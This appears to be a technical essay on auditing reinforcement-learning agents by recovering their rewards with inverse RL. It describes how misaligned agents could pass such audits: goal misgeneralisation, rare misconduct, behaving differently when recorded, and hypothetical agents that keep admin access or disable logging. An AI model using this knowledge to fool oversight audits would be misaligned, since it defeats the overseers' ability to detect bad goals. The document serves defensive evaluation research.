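An earlier version of the model is a useful baseline if the flaw arose between the two stages. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies reward hacking in models that predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, because earlier training of that kind could mask the hacking. An earlier version can't expose a flaw that came from pretraining, so the auditor then needs a baseline without the flaw, such as another company's model or human writing. But the auditor may then learn a reward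 that identifies who wrote the text, a problem Sun and van der Schaar avoided by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself.

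## How a misaligned policy could pass a reward-based audit

A distortion causes an audit to wrongly clear a misaligned agent only if it moves the agent's recovered reward towards the intended one or hides the difference between them. There is no reason to expect most errors to do either. Random noise, for example, usually makes a reward resemble neither the intended goal nor the agent's real one.

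The effect of noise in the recovered reward depends on the auditor's rule. If the auditor passes only agents whose recovered reward closely matches the intended one, agents with noisy rewards will fail, so noise mostly causes false alarms. If the auditor passes every agent whose recovered reward shows no clear sign of a bad goal, agents with noisy rewards will pass. This second rule also passes an agent whose recovered reward neither rewards nor penalizes a flaw because the baseline had the same flaw.

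A misaligned agent can also pass because of how the auditor measures the distance between the recovered reward and the intended one. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for running a safety check and −1 for skipping it, and the agent's real reward is the opposite. The Euclidean distance between the two is 2.83. If training flattens the recovered reward to a tenth of its real size, the distance falls to 1.56. An auditor with a threshold of 2 would then pass the agent, although the recovered reward still favours skipping the check. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) rejects Euclidean distance for this kind of reason. It uses a version of STARC that removes shaping and scale before comparing rewards. This distance runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies alike. In this example it stays at 1 however flat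 the reward becomes.

Comparing policies is safer than comparing reward values. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward aligned with a task only if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. A reward can fit an agent's recorded behavior and still fail this test.

| Distortion | False clearance likely when | False alarm likely when | Little effect when |
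|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The auditor reads rewards one step at a time, and shaping has moved the gain from misconduct to a later step | A useful means looks like the agent's goal | The auditor compares optimal policies in the recorded environment |
| States missing from the recording | Both goals recommend the same actions in every recorded state | The network extrapolates a high reward for something harmful | The agent will never reach those states |
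| Flattened or smoothed reward | The auditor looks only for strong signs of a bad goal | The auditor requires a strong preference for the intended goal | The auditor rescales rewards, and their order has survived |
| Memorised recordings | The peaks happen to fall on good behaviour | The peaks look like odd preferences | The peaks fall evenly on good and bad behaviour |
| Shortcut features | Skill or style that the intended goal also calls for dominates the reward | An irrelevant feature, such as lighting, looks like a goal | The auditor recognises the feature and discounts it |
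| Dropped behaviour | The misconduct is rare | The rare behaviour is a good one, such as stopping in an emergency | The behaviour has no bearing on the goal |
| Unstable training | The auditor chooses the most benign run | The run stops when the imitator has overshot a good habit | The auditor reports every run |
| Wrong model of choice | Deliberate misconduct counts as error, or inability as lack of interest | A mistake counts as a preference | Only the entropy weight is wrong |

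### Goals that recommend the same actions

Shaping alone can't hide behaviour that is suboptimal for the intended goal in the tested environment. The agent's behaviour stays optimal under the shaped reward, so no potential function can turn that reward into the intended one.

An auditor who reads the reward one step at a time could still miss the problem. Suppose skipping a safety check gives the agent a reward of 1 and leads to a state K, from which it returns to the start for no reward. With γ at 0.9, potential-based shaping with a potential of −2 at K and 0 elsewhere changes the reward to −0.8 for skipping the check and 2 for leaving K. The discounted total is still 1, but the agent now seems to be penalized for skipping the check.

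A deeper problem arises when the agent's real goal and the intended goal lead to the same actions in every situation the auditor checks. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

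If an auditor recorded this agent on its training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would be equal at every recorded step. AIRL could match the agent perfectly and return a reward that is high in the final state, where the coin and the end wall appear together. An auditor who expected the agent to pursue coins would probably interpret this as a reward for coins. The auditor could then wrongly clear the agent even if AIRL had no overfitting, instability or mode dropping, and a better discriminator wouldn't prevent this.

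The agent's goal was hard to identify even outside the training levels. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates how valuable each state is. Its estimates were highest at the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them, which suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. An auditor with access to the critic's estimates would have inferred a goal that the agent's behaviour contradicts.

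Another of their experiments shows how caution about shaping can mislead an auditor. The agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It had come to pursue keys for themselves, so a learned reward for keys would reflect a real goal. An auditor who knows that learned rewards can make means look like ends might wrongly dismiss that reward as an artefact.

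### How often the difference has to appear

Later work measured how often the two goals must differ in training before an agent learns the right one. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

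*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. This is the condition that Brown and colleagues derived for an aligned rational agent, applied to a single level. By Brown and colleagues' definition, an agent that pursues the proxy is therefore aligned in that level. An auditor who passes the agent there is correct, and goes wrong only by applying the verdict to other levels.

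Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that approximate training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. If 1% of levels distinguish the proxy goal from the true one and returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore produce such an agent. In two of their three grid worlds, agents trained in the standard way pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, agents learned the true goal when only 1% did.

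These thresholds give an auditor some hope of detecting a wrong goal, because an agent can keep one even when its training levels contain evidence of it. If 1% of levels distinguish the goals, a random sample of 299 recorded episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one such level. But evidence this rare can be lost in the same ways as the harmful route that an agent took in 2% of episodes.

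An agent's training history can also leave it with goals that its latest training environment never tests. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one goal object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first. Nothing in training had taught these agents to choose between objects, but their choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest.

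The agents kept valuing features of the first goal after training on the second. An auditor who recorded such an agent in its final training mazes, which contained only the second goal, would have no evidence of the older preference. A few dozen episodes in mazes with both objects would probably reveal it, because the preferences are so consistent.

Without a test, it is harder to guess which feature an agent will prefer. Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour. But in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once, so their ranking of features may not carry over to other agents.

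### Skill, rarity and choice of run

Even when the real and intended goals lead to different actions, those actions may be a small part of the agent's behaviour. An agent that wants to reach the end of a CoinRun level and one that wants the coin both have to jump over obstacles and dodge enemies. A clumsy imitator does both badly, so a discriminator can distinguish it from either agent by skill alone. The resulting reward favours competent play, as the designers intended, but barely depends on which goal the agent is pursuing.

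A high correlation between the recovered and intended rewards can therefore mislead. Suppose each reward is the sum of a shared skill component, with a standard deviation of 3, and an independent goal component, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two goal components are uncorrelated, the rewards still correlate at 0.9. If the goal components are exact opposites, the rewards correlate at 0.8. An auditor who required a correlation of at least 0.75 would pass an agent whose goal is the opposite of the one its designers intended.

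Better imitation removes some of this bias, because it leaves smaller differences in skill for the discriminator to detect. But it also makes the learned reward depend more on style. A language model's style may be polite and careful, which an auditor could easily take as evidence of good intentions.

An agent that rarely misbehaves can pass the audit most easily if its misconduct is never recorded, or if the model of how the agent chooses actions treats the misconduct as error. If the only failure is that the imitator doesn't reproduce the misconduct, GAIL's reward may reveal it instead. An agent that knew about the audit might also behave differently than usual while being recorded.

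Unstable training biases an audit only when someone chooses among the results. Suppose 20% of runs on a misaligned agent produce a benign-looking reward. An auditor who expects a benign reward, does five independent runs and reports the most plausible result will report a benign reward 67% of the time, or 89% with ten runs. Runs on the same recording are not fully independent, so the real increase would be smaller. An honest auditor can introduce the same bias by retraining until a reward "makes sense".

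### Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

To infer a reward from behaviour, an auditor needs a model of how the agent chooses actions given its reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied how wrong three common models can be before they give the wrong answer. The optimality model, in which the agent always takes a best action, tolerates no error. In the Boltzmann model, the agent is more likely to take an action the more valuable that action would be if the agent acted optimally afterwards. This model still identifies the correct optimal policies when the agent follows a different rule, as long as the best actions are the most likely and every action has some chance of being taken.

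AIRL uses the third model, in which the agent maximises its return plus an entropy bonus. Skalse and Abate prove that this model still recovers the correct ranking of policies when the auditor has the wrong entropy weight, but not under any other kind of error. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

These results require the ranking or the optimal policies to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. However close the auditor's discount factor is to the agent's, the standard models can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation-like similarity of only 0.5. The same is true of small errors in the dynamics.

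A small error in the discount factor matters because it adds part of the agent's value function to the reward that AIRL recovers, and the value function can be far larger than the agent's actual reward. An audit could then pass a misaligned agent, such as the one that does repairs only to keep its administrator access, because the repairs would look rewarding in themselves, as the designers meant them to be.

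Small differences in behaviour can also hide opposite goals. An agent with a reward of 0.01 for one of two actions chooses that action 50.25% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An auditor would need about 160,000 recorded choices for the first agent's rate to be two standard errors above 50%. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for any continuous model of choice, two nearly identical policies can come from rewards that rank policies in almost opposite ways.

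Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue that mild errors usually do limited harm. They agree that the worst case is bad, and prove that a tiny change in behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But their proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under two assumptions they prove a reassuring bound:

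average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the real and assumed policies

One assumption is that a unique set of parameters fits the data best. The other is that the log probability of every action, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c. If the divergence is 0.02 and c is 1, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. With the same divergence and a c of 0.01, the bound rises to 4, which may be too loose to be useful.

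The experiments support the optimistic view. In three grid worlds, the demonstrator either underestimated how often it would slip or was too short-sighted. The inferred reward was only slightly wrong when the demonstrator's behaviour was close to the assumed model's. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Ten people also gave demonstrations, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the assumed model came closer to the policy learned from these people, the reward error fell, with no sudden failures.

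These experiments were much easier than an audit because the researchers already knew what kind of goal the demonstrator had. In the grid worlds, the only unknown was the size of the reward for reaching the goal. In Lunar Lander, it was the horizontal position of the landing pad. An auditor who fits a neural network doesn't know the kind of goal, and the network can usually represent shaping. Shaping doesn't change the policy, so the log probabilities are flat in the directions that add shaping, and no positive c exists. Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions, and to measuring the error by Euclidean distance.

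If an auditor has a short list of possible goals that predict clearly different behaviour, Hong and colleagues give good reason to think that a slightly wrong model will still pick the right one. Their bound does not give the same assurance for a flexible reward network. It also limits the size of the error but not its direction, so when two goals fit the behaviour almost equally well, a small error could still determine which one the auditor picks.

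Both papers mainly concern human demonstrators. An auditor of an AI system may have some advantages, such as a simulator with known dynamics and a record of the discount factor used in training. But the agent might not plan as far ahead as that discount factor suggests. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of a demonstrator who looks only a few steps ahead and so sees only the nearer of two rewards. An auditor who assumes full foresight would conclude that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the one the demonstrator passed up.

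The same mistake can make an incompetent agent look safe. Suppose an agent would copy a password file if it could find one, but it plans too poorly to find one. The auditor assumes that the agent can find the file, and so concludes that it doesn't want the file. If the developer then improves the agent's planning without changing its goal, the audit's verdict will no longer hold.

### What experiments have tested

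No published experiment appears to have run GAIL or AIRL on a policy with a deliberately planted bad goal to see whether the recovered reward would expose it. Fu and colleagues recovered known rewards with AIRL, but only for ordinary tasks. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes close in method by running AIRL on an already trained agent and using the discriminator's outputs to rate and summarise the agent's decisions. This explains how the agent behaves, but doesn't measure how often a bad goal would go undetected.

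The nearest experiment with planted faults is IR³, which uses a fixed comparison between two language models instead of an adversarial game. Beigi and colleagues studied three kinds of reward hacking: overoptimising an imperfect reward model, writing overlong answers and refusing harmless requests. They knew which fault to look for in each case and had examples of it, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well IR³ would find an unfamiliar one. They say IR³ doesn't need to recover the exact reward used in training, only one that faithfully explains how the model's behaviour changed. That is a reasonable aim for repairing a known fault, but a reward can explain the change and still omit a goal that didn't affect the model's responses to the recorded prompts.

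The CoinRun agent would be a good subject for the missing experiment, because researchers already know that it ignores the coin.

### What a pass is worth

Without such experiments, nobody knows what share of misaligned agents would pass, but we can still calculate how much that share matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are misaligned, and 95% of aligned agents and 60% of misaligned agents pass. Then 855 aligned and 60 misaligned agents pass, so 6.6% of the agents that pass are misaligned, compared with 10% before the audit.

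| Misaligned agents that pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |

In the first row, the audit is worthless because misaligned agents pass as often as aligned ones. An auditor who records CoinRun agents only on their training levels is in this position. In the second row, a pass provides little reassurance, but a fail raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to 47%. A weak audit can therefore be worth running, as long as nobody relies on a pass to clear an agent.

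The same calculation shows that adding test situations can lower the chance of misalignment after a pass more than improving the algorithm can. Misaligned agents could pass 60% of the time overall if 59% of them had goals that were indistinguishable from the intended one in the tested environment and passed 95% of the time, while the other 41% passed 10% of the time. A perfect algorithm that caught everyone in the second group would lower the chance only from 6.6% to 6.1%. If the auditor kept the old algorithm but added situations that distinguished the goals, so that all misaligned agents passed 10% of the time, the chance would fall to 1.2%.

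Choosing among runs makes a pass weaker evidence that an agent is aligned. If 20% of misaligned agents pass on a single run, an agent that passes has a 2.3% chance of being misaligned. If the auditor instead picks the most benign of five independent runs, 67% of misaligned agents pass, along with nearly all aligned ones, and the chance rises to 6.9%.

Repeating the audit helps only if the audits can fail for different reasons. With the 60% pass rate, two passes would leave a 4.2% chance of misalignment if the results were independent for each kind of agent. If both audits used the same recording and missed the same agents, the chance would stay at 6.6%.

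## Tests that expose an unreliable recovered reward

A recovered reward can fit the recorded behavior perfectly and still be wrong, so an auditor has to test more than the fit. The most direct test is to train a new policy on the reward and see how that policy behaves.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

In a retraining test, the auditor freezes the recovered reward, trains a randomly initialised policy on it and compares the result with the audited agent. The test detects rewards that work only with the imitator policy they were trained alongside. By the end of adversarial training, the imitator visits a narrow range of situations, and the reward may be sensible there but meaningless elsewhere. A new policy performs badly at first, so it visits situations outside that range.

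In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues found this failure in AIRL. They used the maze task from the original AIRL experiments and trained nine new policies on each reward. The table gives the average scores.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
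| AIRL, state-only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both imitators did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so an auditor who checked only the imitators would have found nothing wrong. Fu and colleagues had reported that, in the altered maze, new policies trained on a state-only reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The same method can evidently produce a good reward or a useless one on the same task, so an auditor can't rely on a published success.

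McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes retraining fail in preference learning, not adversarial IRL. A simulated judge compares pairs of short clips, the reward is trained to score the preferred clips higher, and a policy trained on the reward produces the next clips. On the half-cheetah task, they used 2,000 comparisons in every run and varied this policy's total training between 1 million and 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

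They suggest this happens because a well-trained policy produces almost only good clips, so the reward learns little about how to get from bad running to good. Their numbers don't apply to AIRL, but the same imbalance occurs late in adversarial training.

A single good retraining result may also be luck. In a grid world where the inner room gives reward and the outer room doesn't, McKinney and colleagues compared single reward networks with averages of five networks across 20 seeds. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. With the averaged networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Single networks sometimes gave very high rewards to places the data hardly covered, and averaging reduced these errors.

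When a new policy behaves unlike the agent, the auditor must find out whether the reward or the training algorithm is at fault. One check is to compare the total recovered reward, including any entropy bonus, that each collects. If the new policy collects less than the agent, the algorithm has failed to find behaviour known to be possible. If it collects more, the agent isn't optimal for the recovered reward, and the reward explains the agent's behaviour badly.

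The auditor must also decide how long to train. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences to learn a correction to a flawed, human-written reward. New policies trained on the repaired rewards, with three seeds per task, were near-optimal at controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. With longer training, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse.

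Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for only as long as the policies used to repair the reward were trained. That is good advice for anyone who wants a working insulin controller, but an auditor should keep training, because the decline shows that the reward has a flaw that a stronger optimiser would find.

Training a new policy on the recovered reward is a weak test for rare misconduct. If an agent takes a harmful route in 2% of episodes and the recovered reward fails to capture this, the new policy always takes the harmless route. Its average score looks right, and an auditor who searches its behaviour for misconduct finds none.

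The test can miss the harmful route even if the recovered reward is exact. The values of the two routes differ by 3.9, and a new policy reproduces the 2% rate of taking the harmful route only if it trains with an entropy bonus of weight 1. With a weight of 0.1, which McKinney and colleagues used in their grid worlds, it would take that route about once in 8 × 10¹⁶ episodes. The auditor should match the entropy weight to the one assumed in the reward, then count specific events instead of comparing averages. A policy that takes the harmful route 2% of the time has a 0.2% chance of avoiding it for 300 episodes.

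### Recording the agent in several environments

A partly wrong reward can also pass because the environment never exposes the error. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three destinations. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The new policy goes to A and passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst choice.

Training a new policy on the recovered reward in an altered environment can expose errors in that reward, as it did for AIRL's state-action reward in the shifted maze. The auditor can also record the audited agent under altered dynamics, which provides information that no amount of data from one environment contains.

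The S-A-B environment shows how. The log odds of choosing action a, which leads to A, are

[r(S, a) − r(S, b)] + 0.9[r(A) − r(B)]

If the auditor swaps the destinations, the plus sign between the brackets becomes a minus. An agent that wants to reach A chooses a 71% of the time before the swap and 29% after it, so the log odds are 0.9 and −0.9. Half their sum is 0, so the agent doesn't care about the action itself. Half their difference is 0.9, so leaving A is worth 1 more than leaving B. An agent that simply likes action a chooses it 71% of the time both before and after the swap.

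This reasoning holds only if the agent has adapted to the swap. A fixed policy that doesn't detect the change will keep choosing *a* out of habit, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the agent prefers it.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two environments are enough. If the same reward explains the policies π₁ and π₂, then for every state and action

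log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

The unknowns are the two value functions, v₁ and v₂. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknowns, whereas a single environment leaves 10 numbers in the reward undetermined. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The S-A-B environment needs rank five but has only four equations, so the value of being at S stays unknown even after the swap.

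The condition held in all 100 random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a 100-cell grid world where the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. It held there too when only the discount factor changed.

Testing an agent in different environments always fails to reveal its preferences about parts of the state that change independently of it, such as the weather. An agent that enjoys sunshine but can't affect the weather behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to it, however many climates the auditor tries. In a grid world with random wind, the reward recovered from four wind distributions was still ambiguous, but it was good enough to train an optimal policy for any other wind distribution. That is enough for an engineer, but an auditor who suspects that an agent prefers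 to work with logging off needs an environment where the agent can switch logging off itself.

The rank condition also assumes that the auditor knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how badly it can mislead with finite data. There are two states, 0 and 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in state 1. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

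The rank condition holds for any β above zero. Yet the reverse of the true reward fits the first environment perfectly and the second almost perfectly, because the agent has almost no influence in either. With β at 0.01, the agent chooses the special action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed reward. The auditor would need about 200,000 recorded choices in state 0 for the agent's rate of choosing the special action to be two standard errors below one half. In a new environment where the agent can stay in state 1 or leave, an agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time, while a policy trained on the reversed reward stays 36% of the time.

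Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that leave behaviour there unaltered, and the angle measures how differently two such sets are oriented. For small angles, their bound on the loss in a new environment grows with the inverse square of the angle, so halving the angle quadruples the bound. In their grid-world experiment, wind pushed one agent north and the other east. Stronger wind increased the angle, and the recovered reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls. An auditor should therefore choose a second environment whose dynamics differ greatly from the first's, in ways that affect what the agent's choices achieve.

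### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An auditor who has written down the intended reward can compare it with the recovered one directly, without training any policy. The comparison has to ignore shaping and scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do this in three steps. First, choose any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and replace each reward R with

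c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the value function of π under R. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers V by Φ, so the potential cancels. Next, divide c by its length, which removes the scale. Then measure the distance between the two results. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, halving the answer gives a scale from 0 to 1.

In the S-A-B environment with a random π, a reward of 1 for leaving A gives V(S) = 2.37, V(A) = 3.13 and V(B) = 2.13. The formula turns this reward into 0.45 for action a at S, −0.45 for action b, and 0 elsewhere. It turns a reward of 0.9 for action a into the same values, so the distance between the two rewards is 0. This is correct because both rewards rank all policies the same way in this environment. After the swap, the same calculation gives a distance of 1.

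EPIC, the older measure from Gleave and colleagues, removes shaping without using the dynamics. It subtracts averages over randomly drawn states and actions from each reward, then converts the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The table compares several rewards with the one for leaving A. For EPIC, every combination of state, action and next state counts equally.

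| Reward compared with "1 for leaving A" | STARC, original environment | STARC, after the swap | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for arriving at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 for taking action a at S | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 for leaving B | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

EPIC detects the difference in the second row without any swap, because it also compares the rewards on moves that can't happen in the original environment. This is useful when both rewards are formulas, but a neural network's output for an impossible move is unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot teleporting across a room. The paper's measure, DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment, so it compares rewards mostly on moves that could occur. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained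 on learned rewards better than EPIC did.

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD still uses some impossible moves, so it can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that agree on every possible move. They prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. They also tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, where they could calculate the loss. The correlation with the loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC using the same Euclidean distance as the other two.

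Estimates of STARC distance are less reliable in large environments. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, Skalse and colleagues estimated these distances from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90. A random reward scored 1.38, and the exact opposite of the true reward scored 1.71. The ranking was right, but an auditor with a pass mark of 0.5 would have wrongly rejected the shaped copy. An auditor can find a sensible pass mark by first measuring the distance from the intended reward to shaped copies of itself.

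The choice of test data can hide a difference between two rewards. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true maze reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 on data from an expert policy, 0.017 on data from a random policy, and 0.397 on data from a mixture of the two policies. The mixture reached the spot more often because it often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. New policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true reward.

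The audited agent's recorded behavior is like the expert data, so it is the worst data for comparing rewards. The auditor should add data from random policies, half-trained policies and mixtures, and leave out physically impossible moves.

### Probing the reward with altered inputs

Probing tests which features a reward depends on by changing one feature of an input, holding the rest fixed and recording how the reward changes. This can expose shortcuts such as lighting or text length, although KlaskTron-IL's probe showed that a reward can respond in a sensible-looking way but by too little to matter. For images, a saliency map does something similar for every pixel by calculating how much a small change to that pixel would alter the reward.

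Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used both methods on a grid world where the goal appeared in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained a network on data from an expert policy to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. The true reward was the training label, so the task was much easier than IRL.

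The learned reward closely matched the true one in the training environment. But the saliency map showed that it depended almost entirely on the second image, which shouldn't be enough to tell whether the agent has just reached the goal, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. The researchers guessed that the network output 1 whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with made-up images. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0 although the agent had just reached one.

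Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners permanently. The learned reward's outputs changed completely, to about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same true reward as before, because reaching a goal was still the best option. They point out that the learned reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, since the policy would head for that object.

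Probing can raise false alarms about a reward that still produces good behaviour. In the video game Seaquest, a learned reward network relied on the score display. Hiding the score made the reward very noisy, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. The auditor should treat a strange dependence as a hypothesis about where the reward will fail, then test it by building an environment where it should fail and retraining a policy there.

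Michaud and colleagues also warn that finding no problems can create a false sense of security. One reason is that changing one feature at a time misses problems that depend on a combination. Suppose a reward favours a harmful route only when logging is off. In an ordinary harmless episode with logging on, switching to the harmful route lowers the reward and turning logging off may not change it, so the problem shows up only when the auditor changes both. With 20 yes-or-no features, an auditor can still check all 20 single changes and 190 pairs, but larger combinations soon become too numerous.

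### Repeating the run

The easiest way to check for unstable training is to train several rewards from different random seeds, save each at several stopping points and measure the distances between them. This doesn't require knowing the true reward. Gleave and colleagues tracked learned rewards during training in the maze. Those learned from preferences or labelled examples quickly settled close to the true reward, while AIRL's took longer and fluctuated more.

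Repeated runs also protect against cherry-picking, provided the auditor reports all of them. In the earlier example, a misaligned agent looks benign in 20% of runs, so five independent runs would all look benign in only about one in 3,000 audits.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods or data, on the grounds that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. But runs that share a recording also share its gaps and shortcuts, and they may all resolve the ambiguity from shaping in the same way. A tight cluster, like a narrow posterior, shows that the procedure is precise, but the rewards can still be wrong. Agreement is more informative when the runs use different discriminator architectures, imitator algorithms and recordings.

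### Calibrating on planted goals

An auditor can't estimate the probability that a misaligned agent will pass these tests (the false-clearance rate) without also testing agents whose goals the developers already know. Developers train some agents on the intended reward and others on deliberately wrong ones, and an auditor who doesn't know which is which tests them all the same way. The results for the aligned agents can also be used to estimate how often the tests wrongly flag an aligned agent.

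The number of misaligned agents tested has to be fairly large. If none of 30 passes, the true false-clearance rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 agents with no false clearances, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Auditing one agent ten times doesn't count as testing ten agents, because the runs share the same goal and habits.

The choice of goals matters as much as the number. An audit might catch every agent that openly pursues the wrong object and miss every agent whose goal coincides with the intended one in the recording. With 20 agents of the first kind and 10 of the second, the miss rate would be 33%, and a different mix could give almost any other rate. The auditor should report a separate rate for each type of goal, including rare misconduct, means that have become ends, and goals that coincide in the recorded environment.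 Some of the agents should have acquired the wrong goal by accident, as the CoinRun agent did, because planted goals may be unusually easy to detect.

The auditor should also tune the procedure on one set of agents and measure its errors on another. Otherwise the pass mark will fit the planted goals better than new ones.

### The order of the tests

Calibration belongs at the start, since an auditor who sets the pass mark after seeing the audited agent's reward can adjust it to suit the expected verdict. After that, it makes sense to run the cheap tests before the expensive ones:

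1. Calibrate the whole procedure on planted goals and fix the pass marks.
2. Record the audited agent in several environments with very different dynamics, including some where the intended goal and the suspected ones call for different actions. Set one environment's recording aside.
3. Recover rewards with several seeds, settings and stopping points. If they disagree about anything that affects the verdict, stop and report that the method can't reach one.
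4. Probe the rewards for shortcuts, singly and in pairs of features.
5. Measure each reward's distance from the intended one on a broad mixture of data. Gleave and colleagues needed only 17 seconds for a rough EPIC comparison of several rewards in a simple task.
6. Train new policies on the rewards with a strong algorithm, for longer than the imitator trained, and compare how often they and the agent do specific things.
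7. Train new policies in the environment that was set aside, and check whether they do what the agent did there.

The last step is the hardest to pass by luck. A reward that encodes a shortcut or the original environment's value function will often predict the wrong behaviour once the dynamics change, and the auditor already has the agent's real behaviour to compare with the prediction.
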